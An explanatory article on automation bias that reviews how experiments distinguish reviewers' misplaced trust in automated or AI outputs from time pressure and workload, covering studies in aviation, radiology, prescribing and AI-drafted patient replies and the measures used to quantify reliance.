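# Misplaced trust or lack of time: how review studies separate automation bias from workload and time pressure

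## Why a reviewer may approve a wrong AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since looked for it among radiologists, police officers, recruiters and others whose work can include approving a machine's output. These reviewers are expected to catch the machine's mistakes, but experiments show that people often miss them. This failure is usually called automation bias, although a reviewer may also miss a mistake because there was no time to look for it. In that case, a remedy for misplaced trust may not help.

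For example, a doctor might be reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, a task in which doctors have missed errors under experimental conditions. A patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The draft's answer is yes. Her record, one click away, lists warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous to combine with ibuprofen. The doctor reads the draft, signs it and opens the next message.

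The doctor may have trusted the system too much because the last two hundred drafts were fine and this one read just as well. Or the doctor may have had only twenty seconds per message, which is too little time to open a record. A ringing phone may have distracted the doctor, who then read the draft without remembering the warfarin. Or the doctor may have had plenty of time, no distractions and no great trust in the system, but still not opened the record because doing so is tedious and the drafts are usually right.

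Psychologists call people "cognitive misers" because they save mental effort where they can, for example by accepting an answer already on the screen. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, uses this idea to explain why people accept machine-written text with little scrutiny. Effort also depends on what the reviewer stands to gain or lose, so a reviewer may defer to a tool without much trust in it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable at predicting behaviour but still preferred to use them because they lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision.

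The doctor may also approve the reply without relying on the AI, because they don't know that the two drugs interact and would have written the same thing unaided.

### The terms

Because people also make mistakes without machines, researchers measure automation bias as the extra errors that appear when the automated output is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study, published by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1992, in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The measure of automation bias is the difference of 50 percentage points, since the full 75% would include mistakes that pilots make without the automated checklist.

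Shutting down the good engine is a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, a pilot on autopilot makes an omission error by failing to correct a slow loss of altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter is in plain view. The doctor made a commission error by signing the ibuprofen draft. If the doctor had written the reply personally and relied on a drug-interaction alert that never appeared, the same harm would have come from an omission error.

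Complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system that usually works. A nurse who used to check an infusion pump every 15 minutes, but checks it once a shift after months without a fault, has become complacent even if the pump never fails. Complacency therefore differs from automation bias, which shows up in people's decisions rather than in how they monitor a system. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) linked complacency to having several tasks at once and proposed a single model for both complacency and automation bias.

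Verification means checking an automated output against evidence other than the output itself. A doctor can verify the ibuprofen draft by opening the medication list, but not by rereading the draft. In a prescribing experiment by Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi, participants verified less with computerised decision support than without it. When the support was wrong, less verification was associated with more prescribing errors.

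The last two terms describe the reviewer's circumstances. Time pressure is a limit on the time available for each item or batch, or a cue to hurry, such as a countdown displayed beside the draft. Workload is the total demand on the reviewer's attention, including other tasks under way and items waiting. The two often increase together, but either can be high without the other. A doctor who has thirty seconds to review a single message is under time pressure but has little workload. If the same doctor has all afternoon but must supervise a ward and review ninety messages, the workload is heavy even without a time limit or countdown.

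PSQH's patient-safety article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a real drug mix-up in which two people reached the same wrong answer in different ways. The patient was meant to receive Dilantin, a seizure drug, but a member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, as the correct entry in the computerised order system. Later, a nurse noticed that the display on the drug-dispensing cabinet did not match a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, and believed the display.

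The pharmacy worker and the nurse both made commission errors, but Jovchevski and colleagues would classify them differently. They call it weak automation bias when people follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence within reach, and strong automation bias when people have attended to such evidence and follow the machine anyway. The pharmacy worker's error looks like the weak form, and a few more minutes might have prevented it. The nurse had already seen the conflict, so more time would have helped only if the nurse had used it to ring the prescriber.

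### Why the causes are hard to tell apart

Suppose the clinic's records show that the doctor spent eight seconds on the ibuprofen draft. Nearly every explanation for the error is consistent with that figure. The doctor may have read quickly out of trust in the draft, or because sixty messages were still waiting. In the first case, the short reading time is a result of trust; in the second, it is a cause of the error.

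The suspected causes are harder to separate in workplaces because they tend to occur together. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on the risks of medical AI, lists the conditions under which people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors: the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks on hand, and their shift is ending. An ordinary hospital evening can meet all of these conditions. This overlap probably arises because organisations tend to introduce automation where there is more work than staff, and keep it if it mostly works. Errors therefore commonly go unnoticed on busy wards with dependable software, and an observer can't tell from watching the ward whether the workload or the software's dependability is to blame.

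PSQH also links the causes directly, stating that the urge to save effort grows under heavy workload, multitasking and time pressure. If that is right, lack of time works partly through the same mental shortcut that a trusting person uses even with enough time, which makes the two causes even harder to separate.

Reviewers' stated trust in an AI system is a limited guide to how they will review its output. In a study of chest X-ray diagnosis by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality but still relied on it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI before the session were much more confident in their work at the end (a correlation of 0.68), but their comfort had no significant correlation with how complete or valid the work was when graded. A clinic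 that used a trust questionnaire to find careless reviewers could easily pick the wrong ones.

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice give firmer evidence that the advice changes decisions, but most don't establish why. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this effect. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

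Trust is a natural explanation for these large drops because the first suggestions were all correct. But the experiment varied only whether the suggestion was right, not how long the radiologists had or what else they were doing. Radiologists who believed the system and those who just wanted to finish the set would both have contributed to the 19.8%.

### Where the literature has placed workload

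A 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt lists workload and time constraint among the factors that influence it, along with experience, confidence and trust. Goddard (2012) sets out the review at length in a doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, and calls trust "possibly the strongest driving factor". Workload and time pressure strain mental capacity, so people with too much to attend to rely on automated advice to free attention for other things. This improves their performance when the advice is good but leads them to make a new kind of error when it is bad.

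Goddard lists workload as a factor, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Goddard writes that higher workloads "are posited" to increase reliance, and for time pressure cites only one study, which suggested that it could push users towards the decision aid. In one experiment, harder trials instead improved performance, apparently because they led people to inspect the data more closely. In another, the link between perceived workload and complacency depended on how prone the person was to complacency in general.

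Goddard also pooled four healthcare studies that compared clinicians who saw wrong computer advice with clinicians who saw none. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Clinicians erred on 231 of 427 occasions (54%) with the wrong advice and on 172 of 407 (42%) without it. Most of the wrong answers in the advised group might therefore have occurred anyway, and counting every agreement with the computer as automation bias would exaggerate the bias several times over.

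A stricter measure counts only correct answers that people abandoned after seeing the advice. In four other studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after clinicians used the system, despite these reversals. Neither the pooled figure nor the reversal rates can separate trust from haste, because the studies compared having advice with not having it.

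Goddard treats workload as one cause of automation bias, so an overloaded clinician who accepts bad advice shows the bias just as a trusting one does.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They write that automation bias has traditionally been attributed to either over-trust or limited attention, and argue that professional expertise, knowledge of AI, the difficulty of verification and the complexity of explanations also matter. Trust remains central in their account, and in one study of dermatologists it explained up to 24.1% of the variation in reliance. They also report three studies that found no automation bias as such, in which people mainly accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought.

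Romeo and Conti are less clear about workload. At one point they write that overreliance may be a way to reduce mental load "rather than" a mere sign of misplaced trust, which treats the two as alternative explanations. Elsewhere they say that high workload, time pressure and task complexity reinforce overreliance and together contribute to "situational trust", the trust a person has in a system in a particular setting. On that reading, workload affects overreliance partly through trust. The evidence does not establish either reading. Their summary of causes cites one experiment on time pressure, with 40 participants.

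Jovchevski and colleagues take a third view, that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias altogether, even when contrary evidence exists, because the operator had no practical way to use it. Their example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to generate lists of potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved some targets after a few seconds, which another scholar had described as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reject that label to the extent that the analysts lacked time to verify the targets, and instead describe the case as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. The choice of term affects whether the analyst who deferred to the system or whoever set the pace is held responsible for the deaths.

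Most experiments count the extra errors reviewers make, which can come from either haste or misplaced trust. To tell which caused them, an experiment has to change the reviewer's circumstances. Most of the available evidence also concerns recommendations and alerts, where the reviewer accepts or rejects a category or a warning, whereas a drafted reply contains many claims, any of which may need checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias while using a large language model, the kind of AI that writes such drafts. Fluent prose could plausibly make the bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

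If the doctor with the ibuprofen draft would still let the error through with enough time and nothing else to do, the clinic cannot blame haste and has to look at trust, effort or knowledge. If the doctor would catch it under those conditions, more time to review messages may be all that was needed. Extra time could also remove only some of the errors, in which case the size of the reduction matters more than whether there was one.

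## How an experiment can tell trust from lack of time

To find out whether the doctor with the ibuprofen draft was short of time, a researcher could give a group of doctors the same drafts with no time limit and count the errors they still approve. The count would probably fall, but the researcher would learn little about automation bias from that alone, because people make more mistakes when they hurry, with or without an AI. The researcher also needs to know how much hurrying increases errors among doctors who answer the same messages on their own. If the increase is just as large for them, hurrying doesn't make the wrong drafts more dangerous.

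### Building the experiment

The researcher first decides which of the AI's drafts will contain mistakes. For example, the researcher might plant an error in the drafts for 25 of 100 patient messages. Every doctor works from these same drafts, hurried or not. With a live system, the drafts in the hurried session might happen to be worse, and the extra errors would look like an effect of time pressure.

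In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) controlled the AI in this way. Their participants followed logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its average accuracy was 0.70, with half credit for the inferior medicine. The first two recommendations were always the best ones, because earlier research had found that people who see an AI fail early can come to distrust it.

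Next, the researcher varies the time and keeps everything else the same. "Ample" time has to be long enough that an unaided doctor would do no better with more. Two minutes is not ample if opening the record and reading the medication list takes three.

The last requirement is an unaided arm, in which doctors answer the same messages without drafts, again at both speeds. The messages must be the same because the items that an AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, measured over-reliance as how often people were wrong when the AI was wrong. Among participants who saw only the AI's label, this was 66% for tutors and 75.5% for people recruited online. Participants who saw no AI output could not have relied on it, but they also got some of these questions wrong, though significantly less often.

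Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the full design with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's predictions. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that made its own mistakes. This is more realistic than planting mistakes, but it gives researchers less control over their number and severity.

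The same design can also test workload. The researcher can replace the countdown with a second task or a longer queue of items.

### Two invented results

For the items on which the AI is wrong, the automation effect at a given time limit t is the extra error that the advice brings:

AB(t) = error rate with wrong advice − unaided error rate

The interaction is the change in this effect when time is short:

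Interaction = AB(tight) − AB(ample)

The table shows two invented sets of results. In both, unaided doctors make errors on 20% of the messages when they have ample time and 35% when time is short.

| Invented example | Time | Unaided errors | Errors with wrong advice | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady bias | Ample | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Steady bias | Tight | 35% | 60% | 25 points |
| Bias under haste | Ample | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
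| Bias under haste | Tight | 35% | 60% | 25 points |

In the steady-bias case, the interaction is zero because time pressure adds 15 points of error and the draft adds 25, each regardless of the other. Giving doctors more time would cut errors on wrong drafts from 60% to 45%, but the 25 points due to the AI would remain. In the haste case, the interaction is 23 points, and more time removes nearly all of the AI's effect.

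The tight-time rows are identical, so a researcher who studied only busy doctors could not tell the two situations apart. Without the unaided arm, a researcher would see errors on wrong drafts rise from 45% to 60% under steady bias and might conclude that time pressure makes doctors more prone to automation bias, even though errors would have risen by the same 15 points without any AI.

The subtraction also removes errors that come from not knowing about the drug interaction, because those occur in both arms. It does not separate trust from effort. Bias that stays the same regardless of time pressure could come from doctors who believe the drafts or from doctors who find checking tedious, and bias under time pressure could come from doctors who trust the drafts all along but act on that trust only when rushed. The statistical interaction does show whether more time would reduce the harm,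 which a clinic needs to know before paying for more time.

### When more reliance is sensible

Researchers generally expect people to rely more on tools when time is short. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this expectation to test its proposed measure of reliance on AI. Twenty participants had one hour to build a web application with AI tools, and another twenty had four hours. If the measure works, the one-hour group should score higher.

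Relying more on the AI can also be the right decision when time is short. A doctor who answers 80% of messages correctly alone has little reason to defer to an AI that is right on 75%, unless the doctor can tell when the AI is likely to be right. If haste cuts the doctor's accuracy to 65%, the AI becomes the more accurate of the two. Deferring to it more often will then produce more correct replies overall, although the doctor will also accept more of its mistakes.

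The invented example of bias under haste can be extended to show this. Suppose that 75 of the 100 drafts are right, that hurried doctors err on 10% of those, and that they still err on 60% of the 25 wrong ones. They make 7.5 errors on the right drafts and 15 on the wrong ones, or 22.5 in total. Without the AI, they would make 35. The automation effect is 25 points, yet taking the AI away would add 12.5 errors per hundred messages. An experimenter who reports only the wrong-advice trials would miss this benefit. (The sum treats all errors as equally bad, which a clinic might not.)

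Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, formally separate relying too much on an AI from judging poorly when to rely on it. They define reliance only for cases in which the person and the AI disagree, because when they agree, we can't tell whether one followed the other. The reliance level is the probability that the final answer is the AI's in these cases. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the two answers as well as possible. A person over-relies if their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's.

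This comparison uses four scores. R is the ideal decision-maker's score, and R₀ is the better of the scores from always following the person or always following the AI. B is the score people actually achieve. Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who accepts the AI's answer exactly as often as they did. The framework splits their shortfall into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

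Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

If R is 0.90, R₀ 0.80, Rᵐ 0.88 and B 0.82 (invented numbers), reliance loss is 0.2 and discrimination loss is 0.6. These people follow the AI about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions, so telling them to trust it less would help little. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone who misjudges the AI's accuracy may need to see its record, while someone who knows the record but still chooses badly may lack the motivation to look closely at each case. A hurried doctor might also choose badly for lack of time, so it would be useful to calculate both losses separately with ample time and under time pressure.

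Few experiments on time pressure report anything this detailed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, argues that the field still needs to agree on objective measures of appropriate reliance.

### What to count

The overreliance rate, the simplest of the common measures, is the share of wrong-advice trials on which the final answer matches the AI's. Reviewers don't have to give an answer before seeing the AI's, so the measure suits tasks in which the AI's output appears straight away. However, it also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. Definitions also vary. Swaroop and colleagues counted matches with inferior medicines as well as wrong ones, so their rate is hard to compare with one based only on outright errors.

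The switch rate is the share of cases in which a person changes an initial answer to match the AI's. It counts both good and bad changes, so a high rate may only mean that the AI was often right. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, therefore also reports how often people switched to a correct AI answer and how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Asking for an initial answer also changes the task. A doctor who must commit to a reply before seeing the draft has already thought about the drug interaction, which may prevent the error the researcher wants to measure.

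An accepted negative consultation, the stricter measure in Goddard's review, is a case in which wrong advice overturns a correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing each expert's two estimates of the same image, the first made without AI and the second made with it two weeks later. An estimate counted as correct if it correctly placed the share of tumour cells above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for one kind of DNA test. The gap limited the first estimate's influence on the second, but people do not always read an image the same way twice, so some experts might have crossed the threshold even without AI. Measuring how many would require a second unaided reading.

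The measured rate also depends on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all AI-assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 messages, 25 of which have wrong drafts. The doctor is initially right on 20 of those 25, then abandons five of the correct answers. That is 5% of all messages but 25% of the correct answers that a wrong draft could have changed. If the AI made fewer mistakes, the 5% would fall even if the doctor remained just as easy to mislead.

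For numerical judgements, researchers often use the weight of advice, where I is the person's initial estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the final one:

Weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

If a pathologist starts at 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40%, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. The weight is undefined when the AI agrees with the initial estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It is negative if the pathologist moves away from the advice and above 1 if the pathologist overshoots it. Researchers often clip these values to 0 or 1, which can hide unusual reactions.

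Rosbach and colleagues instead used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

Normalised weight = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

This loses the direction of the change. Suppose two pathologists both start at 20% and the AI advises 60%. One who moves to 30% scores 0.25, and so does one who rejects the advice and drops to 0%. For this reason they also estimated the weights by regression, treating the final estimate as a weighted average of the person's initial estimate and the AI's. When both estimates come from the same image, they tend to rise and fall together, which makes their influences hard to separate by regression. A high weight in any of these versions amounts to bias only if the advice was bad.

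Signal-detection measures separate a person's ability to spot errors from their willingness to object. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI as a detection task of this kind and lists too little presentation time among the things that impair it, along with poor interfaces and lapses of attention or motivation. A hit is a wrong draft that the doctor flags, and a false alarm is a correct draft that the doctor flags. The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve:

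Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Response bias: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose a careful doctor flags 84% of wrong drafts and 16% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A second doctor, who flags 50% of wrong drafts and 2% of right ones, also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about 1. This doctor can tell right drafts from wrong ones just as well but needs much stronger evidence to object, as one might expect of somebody who trusts the system. A third doctor, in a rush, flags 69% of wrong drafts and 31% of right ones, which gives a c of 0, like the first doctor's, but a d′ of only about 1.

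Real reviewers are unlikely to fall neatly into these two groups. Someone who trusts the drafts enough to stop opening records will also lose sensitivity, and someone in a hurry may object less because objecting takes time.

### Accuracy as a curve over time

Two time limits give only two points, and the result can depend on where the researcher put them. A fuller method measures accuracy at several limits and fits a curve:

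A(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t greater than δ, and 0 before that

Here A(t) is accuracy after time t, usually measured as d′, so that 0 means guessing. The intercept δ is the time when a person begins to do better than chance. The rate β sets how quickly accuracy then rises, and the ceiling λ is the level it approaches with unlimited time. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a study of language processing that uses the same curve, combines the intercept and rate into a single time, δ + 1/β, when accuracy has reached about 63% of its ceiling.

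More time makes up for a low rate but not for a low ceiling. Consider two hypothetical reviewers who both start to beat chance after two seconds. The first has a ceiling of 1.5 and a rate of 0.2 per second, and the second has a ceiling of 3 and a rate of 0.0625 per second. After ten seconds, both have a d′ of about 1.2 and look equally poor. After a minute, the first has reached only 1.5, while the second has reached 2.9.

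*Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* reports that the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren argued for measuring such curves for these reasons. He distinguished curves made by imposing different deadlines from curves made by sorting one experiment's answers by how long people took. Imposing deadlines is safer for studying automation bias, since doctors who choose to read quickly may do so because they trust the automation.

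To apply the method to wrong drafts, a researcher would fit one curve to unaided answers and another to answers given with wrong advice. If the advice lowers the ceiling, some of the harm will remain no matter how much time the doctors have. If it lowers only the rate, the curves will meet given enough time.

Liechty's doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (2019), used this kind of curve to study airport luggage screening. Sixty participants, thirty in each of two experiments, looked for a knife in X-ray images of bags. Each image stayed on screen for a quarter of a second to three seconds before a jumble of other bags replaced it. Participants then decided whether to stop the bag or let it pass.

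Each participant did 200 trials unaided and 200 with each of two aids. One aid drew a yellow circle around the area most likely to hold a knife. The other put a red frame around the image to recommend stopping the bag or a green frame to recommend passing it. The aids were 90% reliable in one experiment and 60% reliable in the other, and participants knew the figure in advance.

When the aids were 90% reliable, the average ceiling was 2.39 without an aid, 2.62 with the coloured frame and 2.98 with the circle. Only the difference between the circle and no aid had substantial support, and that support was still modest, with the data about five times as likely if the circle raised the ceiling as if it did not. The time needed to approach the ceiling did not appear to change, as the data were about six times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. According to Liechty, the circle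 let people check their judgement within a smaller area. When the aids were 60% reliable, neither improved sensitivity over working alone.

The circle therefore seems to have helped in a way that more viewing time would not have. But the ceilings are extrapolated from viewing times of at most three seconds, and the curve could not be fitted for five participants in one experiment and nine in the other, some of whom had done better at a quarter of a second than at longer times.

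The results also combine trials with right and wrong advice, so they show how a mostly correct aid affects overall performance, but not whether a wrong frame misleads people more when they have less time. There were too few trials to answer that for each person. If the trials were split evenly among the viewing times, a participant with the 90% reliable frame saw only about four wrong recommendations at each viewing time.

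### What can spoil the comparison

Studies often have too few wrong-advice trials, because researchers make the AI right most of the time so that it seems credible. Estimating the interaction takes especially many trials, because it combines the uncertainty of four error rates. If each rate in the invented table came from 100 independent decisions, the 95% margin of error on the interaction would be about 18 points either way. A researcher could only just detect the 23-point interaction under haste. An estimate of zero under steady bias would still be compatible with a true interaction of 15 points, so "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that time doesn't matter.

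Rosbach and colleagues had only 38 accepted negative consultations to divide between the timed and untimed conditions, and an experiment on face matching also had few wrong trials. Planting more errors would help, but reviewers who meet as many mistakes as the radiologists did in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues may become more careful than they would be at work. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying that study's figures directly to practice.

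Longer experiments can also expose each person to more wrong advice. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close to each other, alone or with a 90% reliable aid. If half of those decisions were aided, each person received about 120 pieces of wrong advice, but few hospitals could spare their doctors for an experiment that long.

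Carry-over occurs when one condition changes how people behave in the next, as when participants in the alien puzzles kept working fast after the timers were removed. Giving each participant only one time limit avoids this but requires more participants. Practice can cause a related problem when people see the same items twice. Rosbach and colleagues varied the order of the timed and untimed images but always ran the unaided round first, so practice could explain some of the AI's apparent effect.

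Error rates also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how many errors wrong advice can add. If unaided doctors err on 20% of messages, wrong advice can add at most 80 points, but if they err on 35%, it can add only 65. In the example of steady bias, the 25 points added are 31% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct with ample time and 38% with tight time, so by that measure the advice does slightly more damage under pressure. Measured as a ratio, the effect is smaller under pressure, because wrong advice multiplies errors by 2.25 with ample time and by 1.7 with tight time. A small interaction can therefore change direction with the choice of scale, whereas the one in the haste example is large on all three scales.

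It also matters whether an experiment limits viewing or responding. Liechty limited viewing, so participants could think for as long as they liked once the bag had disappeared. Other psychologists limit responding. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes a method in which participants wait for a tone and must answer within about 300 milliseconds of it, which cuts off thinking as well as looking.

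A time limit on the whole batch is closer to office work but harder to interpret, because people can save time on items they trust and spend it on others. Swaroop and colleagues combined a batch timer with a 60-second timer for each puzzle. When the puzzle timer ran out, it turned red and counted into negative numbers, but participants could continue. This second timer spread the pressure evenly across the batch. The countdown in the tumour-cell experiment did restrict what participants could do once it expired. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown may not reproduce.

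### Did reviewers use the time they had?

A simpler test uses only one time limit. If reviewers approve wrong outputs well before their time runs out, the limit itself probably did not prevent them from checking.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which 377 people judged images with the help of AI recommendations. Each person did 160 rounds, with a limit of 60 seconds per round. Only 68 of the 60,320 rounds (about 0.11%) reached the limit, and the rate did not differ between the two versions of the experiment. The median participant finished everything in 40 minutes, or at most 15 seconds per round on average. A longer limit would therefore have prevented very few of the mistakes people made with the AI.

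However, participants may leave time unused for reasons other than trust. Online participants often earn more per hour by finishing sooner, which gives them a reason to hurry that timing data doesn't show. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it covered. Five of those had recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker or absent in studies that gave experts a task resembling their own work. The survey suggests that many participants who accepted wrong recommendations may have had no incentive to check them.

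The test also works poorly when reviewers can spend leftover time on something else. A doctor with a two-minute limit per message who signs after twenty seconds may be saving the rest for the sixty messages still waiting. To rule that out, the researcher would have to keep the doctor on each message for the full two minutes, so that signing early saves no time, and record whether the doctor opens the medication list during that time.

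## Flight simulation: watching automation with and without other tasks

Researchers can also test for a lack of attention by changing how many tasks people do at once, while keeping time limits the same. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, did this with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people watched an automated system for failures, either as their only task or while doing two other tasks by hand. Those who only watched the system detected failures very efficiently, while those with other tasks missed many, but only when the automation's reliability stayed constant.

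### Three tasks on one screen

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the three-task version, which 24 adults aged 19 to 43 completed. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they kept two tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from several others, while pumps occasionally stopped working for a minute. In the monitoring task, they watched four dials showing temperature and pressure. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from its normal position, which signalled a fault.

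Participants always did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand, but an automated routine dealt with most of the malfunctions on the dials. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself. Not pressing the key counted as an omission error.

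Reliability was constant for one group. Half of this group had a routine that caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%), and the other half had one that caught nine (56.25%). For the second group, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore had the same average reliability, just under 72%.

Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, with instructions to give them equal attention. The researchers then told them that the monitoring was automated and that they should focus on tracking and fuel. They also warned that the automated routine was not completely reliable and that participants would have to catch whatever it missed. Four half-hour sessions followed. For the last 20 minutes of the fourth, the researchers switched the routine off to simulate a total failure.

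The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In each of the next eleven blocks, the group with variable reliability detected significantly more failures. Its detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the routine shut down altogether, the constant-reliability group improved but did not match the other group.

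The better monitors did not neglect their other work, since both groups did about equally well at tracking and fuel management. Both groups also responded to failures at about the same speed.

The other experiment in the 1993 paper removed the tracking and fuel tasks. People who only had to watch the dials detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

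### Load and reliability both mattered

The usual inference is that complacency requires competing tasks. The dials and the automation were the same in both experiments, yet constant reliability led to poor monitoring only when people had other tasks. On this evidence, a hospital that wants its staff to catch a faulty alarm system should first look at what else they have to do during the shift.

However, a heavy load alone did not cause poor monitoring. During the practice session, when participants did all three tasks without automation, both groups detected malfunctions at similarly high rates. Parasuraman and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which people monitored the dials themselves while the computer sometimes took over one of their other tasks. This help made them faster at spotting malfunctions and probably somewhat more accurate, but the benefit faded with practice.

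These results come close to providing the unaided arm that a test of automation bias needs. The extra tasks seem to have done little lasting harm when monitoring was not automated, but they did a great deal when the automation was constantly reliable. This resembles the invented example of bias under haste, in which the automation did most harm when people were short of time.

However, tiredness or boredom could explain part of the drop, because the practice session lasted ten minutes and the automated sessions added up to two hours. The instructions also changed from giving the tasks equal attention to focusing on two of them, so some participants may have missed failures because they did as the researchers asked.

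Participants who skipped most checks of the dials to keep the target centred might have been making a reasonable trade-off. To be sure of catching every failure, they had to look at the dials at least once every ten seconds, or about sixty times per block. With the more reliable routine, they would find two failures in those sixty checks. But the variable-reliability group caught most of the failures without doing worse at tracking or fuel, which suggests that participants had attention to spare.

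Load cannot be the whole explanation, because that group had the same three tasks and the same instructions but kept watching the dials. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter a device and that hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. People form a settled idea of how good automation is when its reliability is imperfect but constant, and not when it changes every ten minutes.

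A settled and overly favourable idea of a machine is close to what most people mean by misplaced trust. The experiments therefore support both explanations. The same monitoring failure largely disappeared when the researchers removed the competing tasks, and also when they kept the tasks but varied the automation's reliability. A clinic in this position would have two possible remedies, although deliberately making software less predictable is hardly practical.

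Within the constant-reliability group, people whose automated routine missed seven malfunctions per block monitored no better or worse than people whose routine missed two. If trust simply followed the automation's record, the less reliable routine should have made people more watchful. But each subgroup had only about six people, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

### Rare failures, central displays and longer training

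Two to seven failures every ten minutes is far more than a pilot or doctor would expect from working equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could still limit performance after a total failure if the automation were 99% reliable or better, but they did not test automation that reliable.

When failures are that rare, people may miss them even without competing tasks. People who watch for infrequent signals tend to detect fewer of them over time, a well-established effect called the vigilance decrement. This is a reason to be careful about claiming that people monitor poorly only when they are busy.

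People in the earlier studies may also have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere, since the dials were off to one side of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the automated display to the centre and tested 12 people who were not pilots. Six had a routine that was always 87.5% reliable, and for the other six, reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Monitoring was again poor with constant reliability and good with variable reliability.

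With six people per group, the experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit from the central position, but it does show that a convenient display is not enough. Putting the medication list next to the ibuprofen draft would save the doctor a click, but the doctor would still have to read the list.

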